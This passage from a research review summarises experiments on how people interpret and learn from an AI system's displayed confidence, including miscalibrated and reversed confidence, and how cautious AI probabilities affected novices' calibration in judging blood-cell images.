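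The experiment does show that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are almost useless. Fifteen pieces of advice were labelled high or low confidence, but only eight labels were right, meaning high for correct advice or low for incorrect advice. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study similarly kept relying on their own confidence when deceptive questions had made it nearly uninformative.

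The effect was again much smaller in people's reports than in their choices. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the usefulness of calibrated advice at 2.21 and miscalibrated advice at 2.09, although the two differed greatly in how much they helped. Their ratings depended more on how confident the system seemed, averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

### Learning what an AI system's confidence means

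If people can learn how to interpret an AI system's confidence, it may matter less whether the displayed numbers are accurate. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn this. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly saw moving coloured dots, then an AI system's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They judged whether the system was right and then found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the confidence meant.

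The system was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In one version its confidence was centred on 50%, in two it was generally too high or too low, and in the last it was reversed, so that low confidence meant the system was probably right.

| AI system's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
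| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard version, but reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversed version still had 60% accuracy or lower, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the system's confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that it is right:

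log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here *b* is general trust in the system, and *w* is how strongly the estimate depends on the displayed confidence. On average, people started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they expected the system to be right about 65% of the time when it displayed 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it displayed 90%.

After each trial, the model changes *b* in proportion to *g* − *v*, and *w* in proportion to (*g* − *v*) × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), where *g* is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the system reports 90% and is wrong, the participant's estimate *v* was too high, so both *b* and *w* fall. If the system reports 10% and is right, *b* rises, but *w* still falls because the logarithm is negative. When confidence is reversed, both cases therefore lower *w*, while their effects on *b* partly cancel out.

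For people who learned the reversed version, *w* fell to an average of −2.15, meaning that they treated high confidence as a sign of error. For those who didn't learn it, *w* ended near zero, meaning that they had stopped using the displayed confidence as a guide.

In the overconfident version, the fitted averages imply that people at first expected the system to be right whenever it reported confidence above about 25%. By the end, this cut-off had risen to about 66%, fairly close to the best value of 75%. People's decisions improved because they had learned a better cut-off, even though the displayed confidence stayed just as inaccurate.

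The conditions for learning were unusually good. People got immediate feedback, and the system's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that a perfect learner would have been right 97% of the time. People also had no answer of their own to weigh against the system's. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study had their own answers and much less informative labels, and the procedure as described didn't include telling them whether the advice was right. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and never checks the answer is in a similar position.

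### An AI system that teaches people to be less certain

An AI system's confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves after they stop using it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgments and saw the right answer after each. They then made 100 more, and after each they saw the prediction of an AI system that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or the AI system.

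One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as the mean squared gap between the participants' probabilities and how often the cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

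This makes sense given how accurate the novices were. They classified only about 70% of the cells correctly at the start, yet almost half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. A well-calibrated system with 94% accuracy also has to give extreme probabilities most of the time, so the novices saw a level of certainty that their own accuracy didn't justify. For the novices who saw the cautious system, fitted curves imply that cells they rated 95% likely to be blasts were blasts about 73% of the time before they saw it and about 83% afterwards.

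The novices had become less certain in general without learning which cells warranted less certainty. They improved no more than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells. Stone and Opel's calibration feedback had a similar effect without any AI system.

The experiment measured the probabilities people reported, and whether a shift in those probabilities would change their choices depends on the threshold for acting. If every judgment moves part of the way towards 50%, none crosses 50%, so people who call a cell a blast whenever that seems more likely than not would make the same calls. But if a hospital sends a cell to a specialist whenever the chance of a blast is at least 10%, a novice who now gives 15% to cells they would once have given 5% will refer more of them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the training would help people decide when to follow the AI system, because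 the final test offered no advice.

The best display for teaching people may therefore be a poor one for advising them. The cautious probabilities improved novices' calibration, whereas Nizri and colleagues got people to follow forecasts more closely by making the displayed probabilities more extreme. Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI system look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. The blood-cell study recommends keeping a system's calibrated probabilities available to users and labeling any version altered for teaching.
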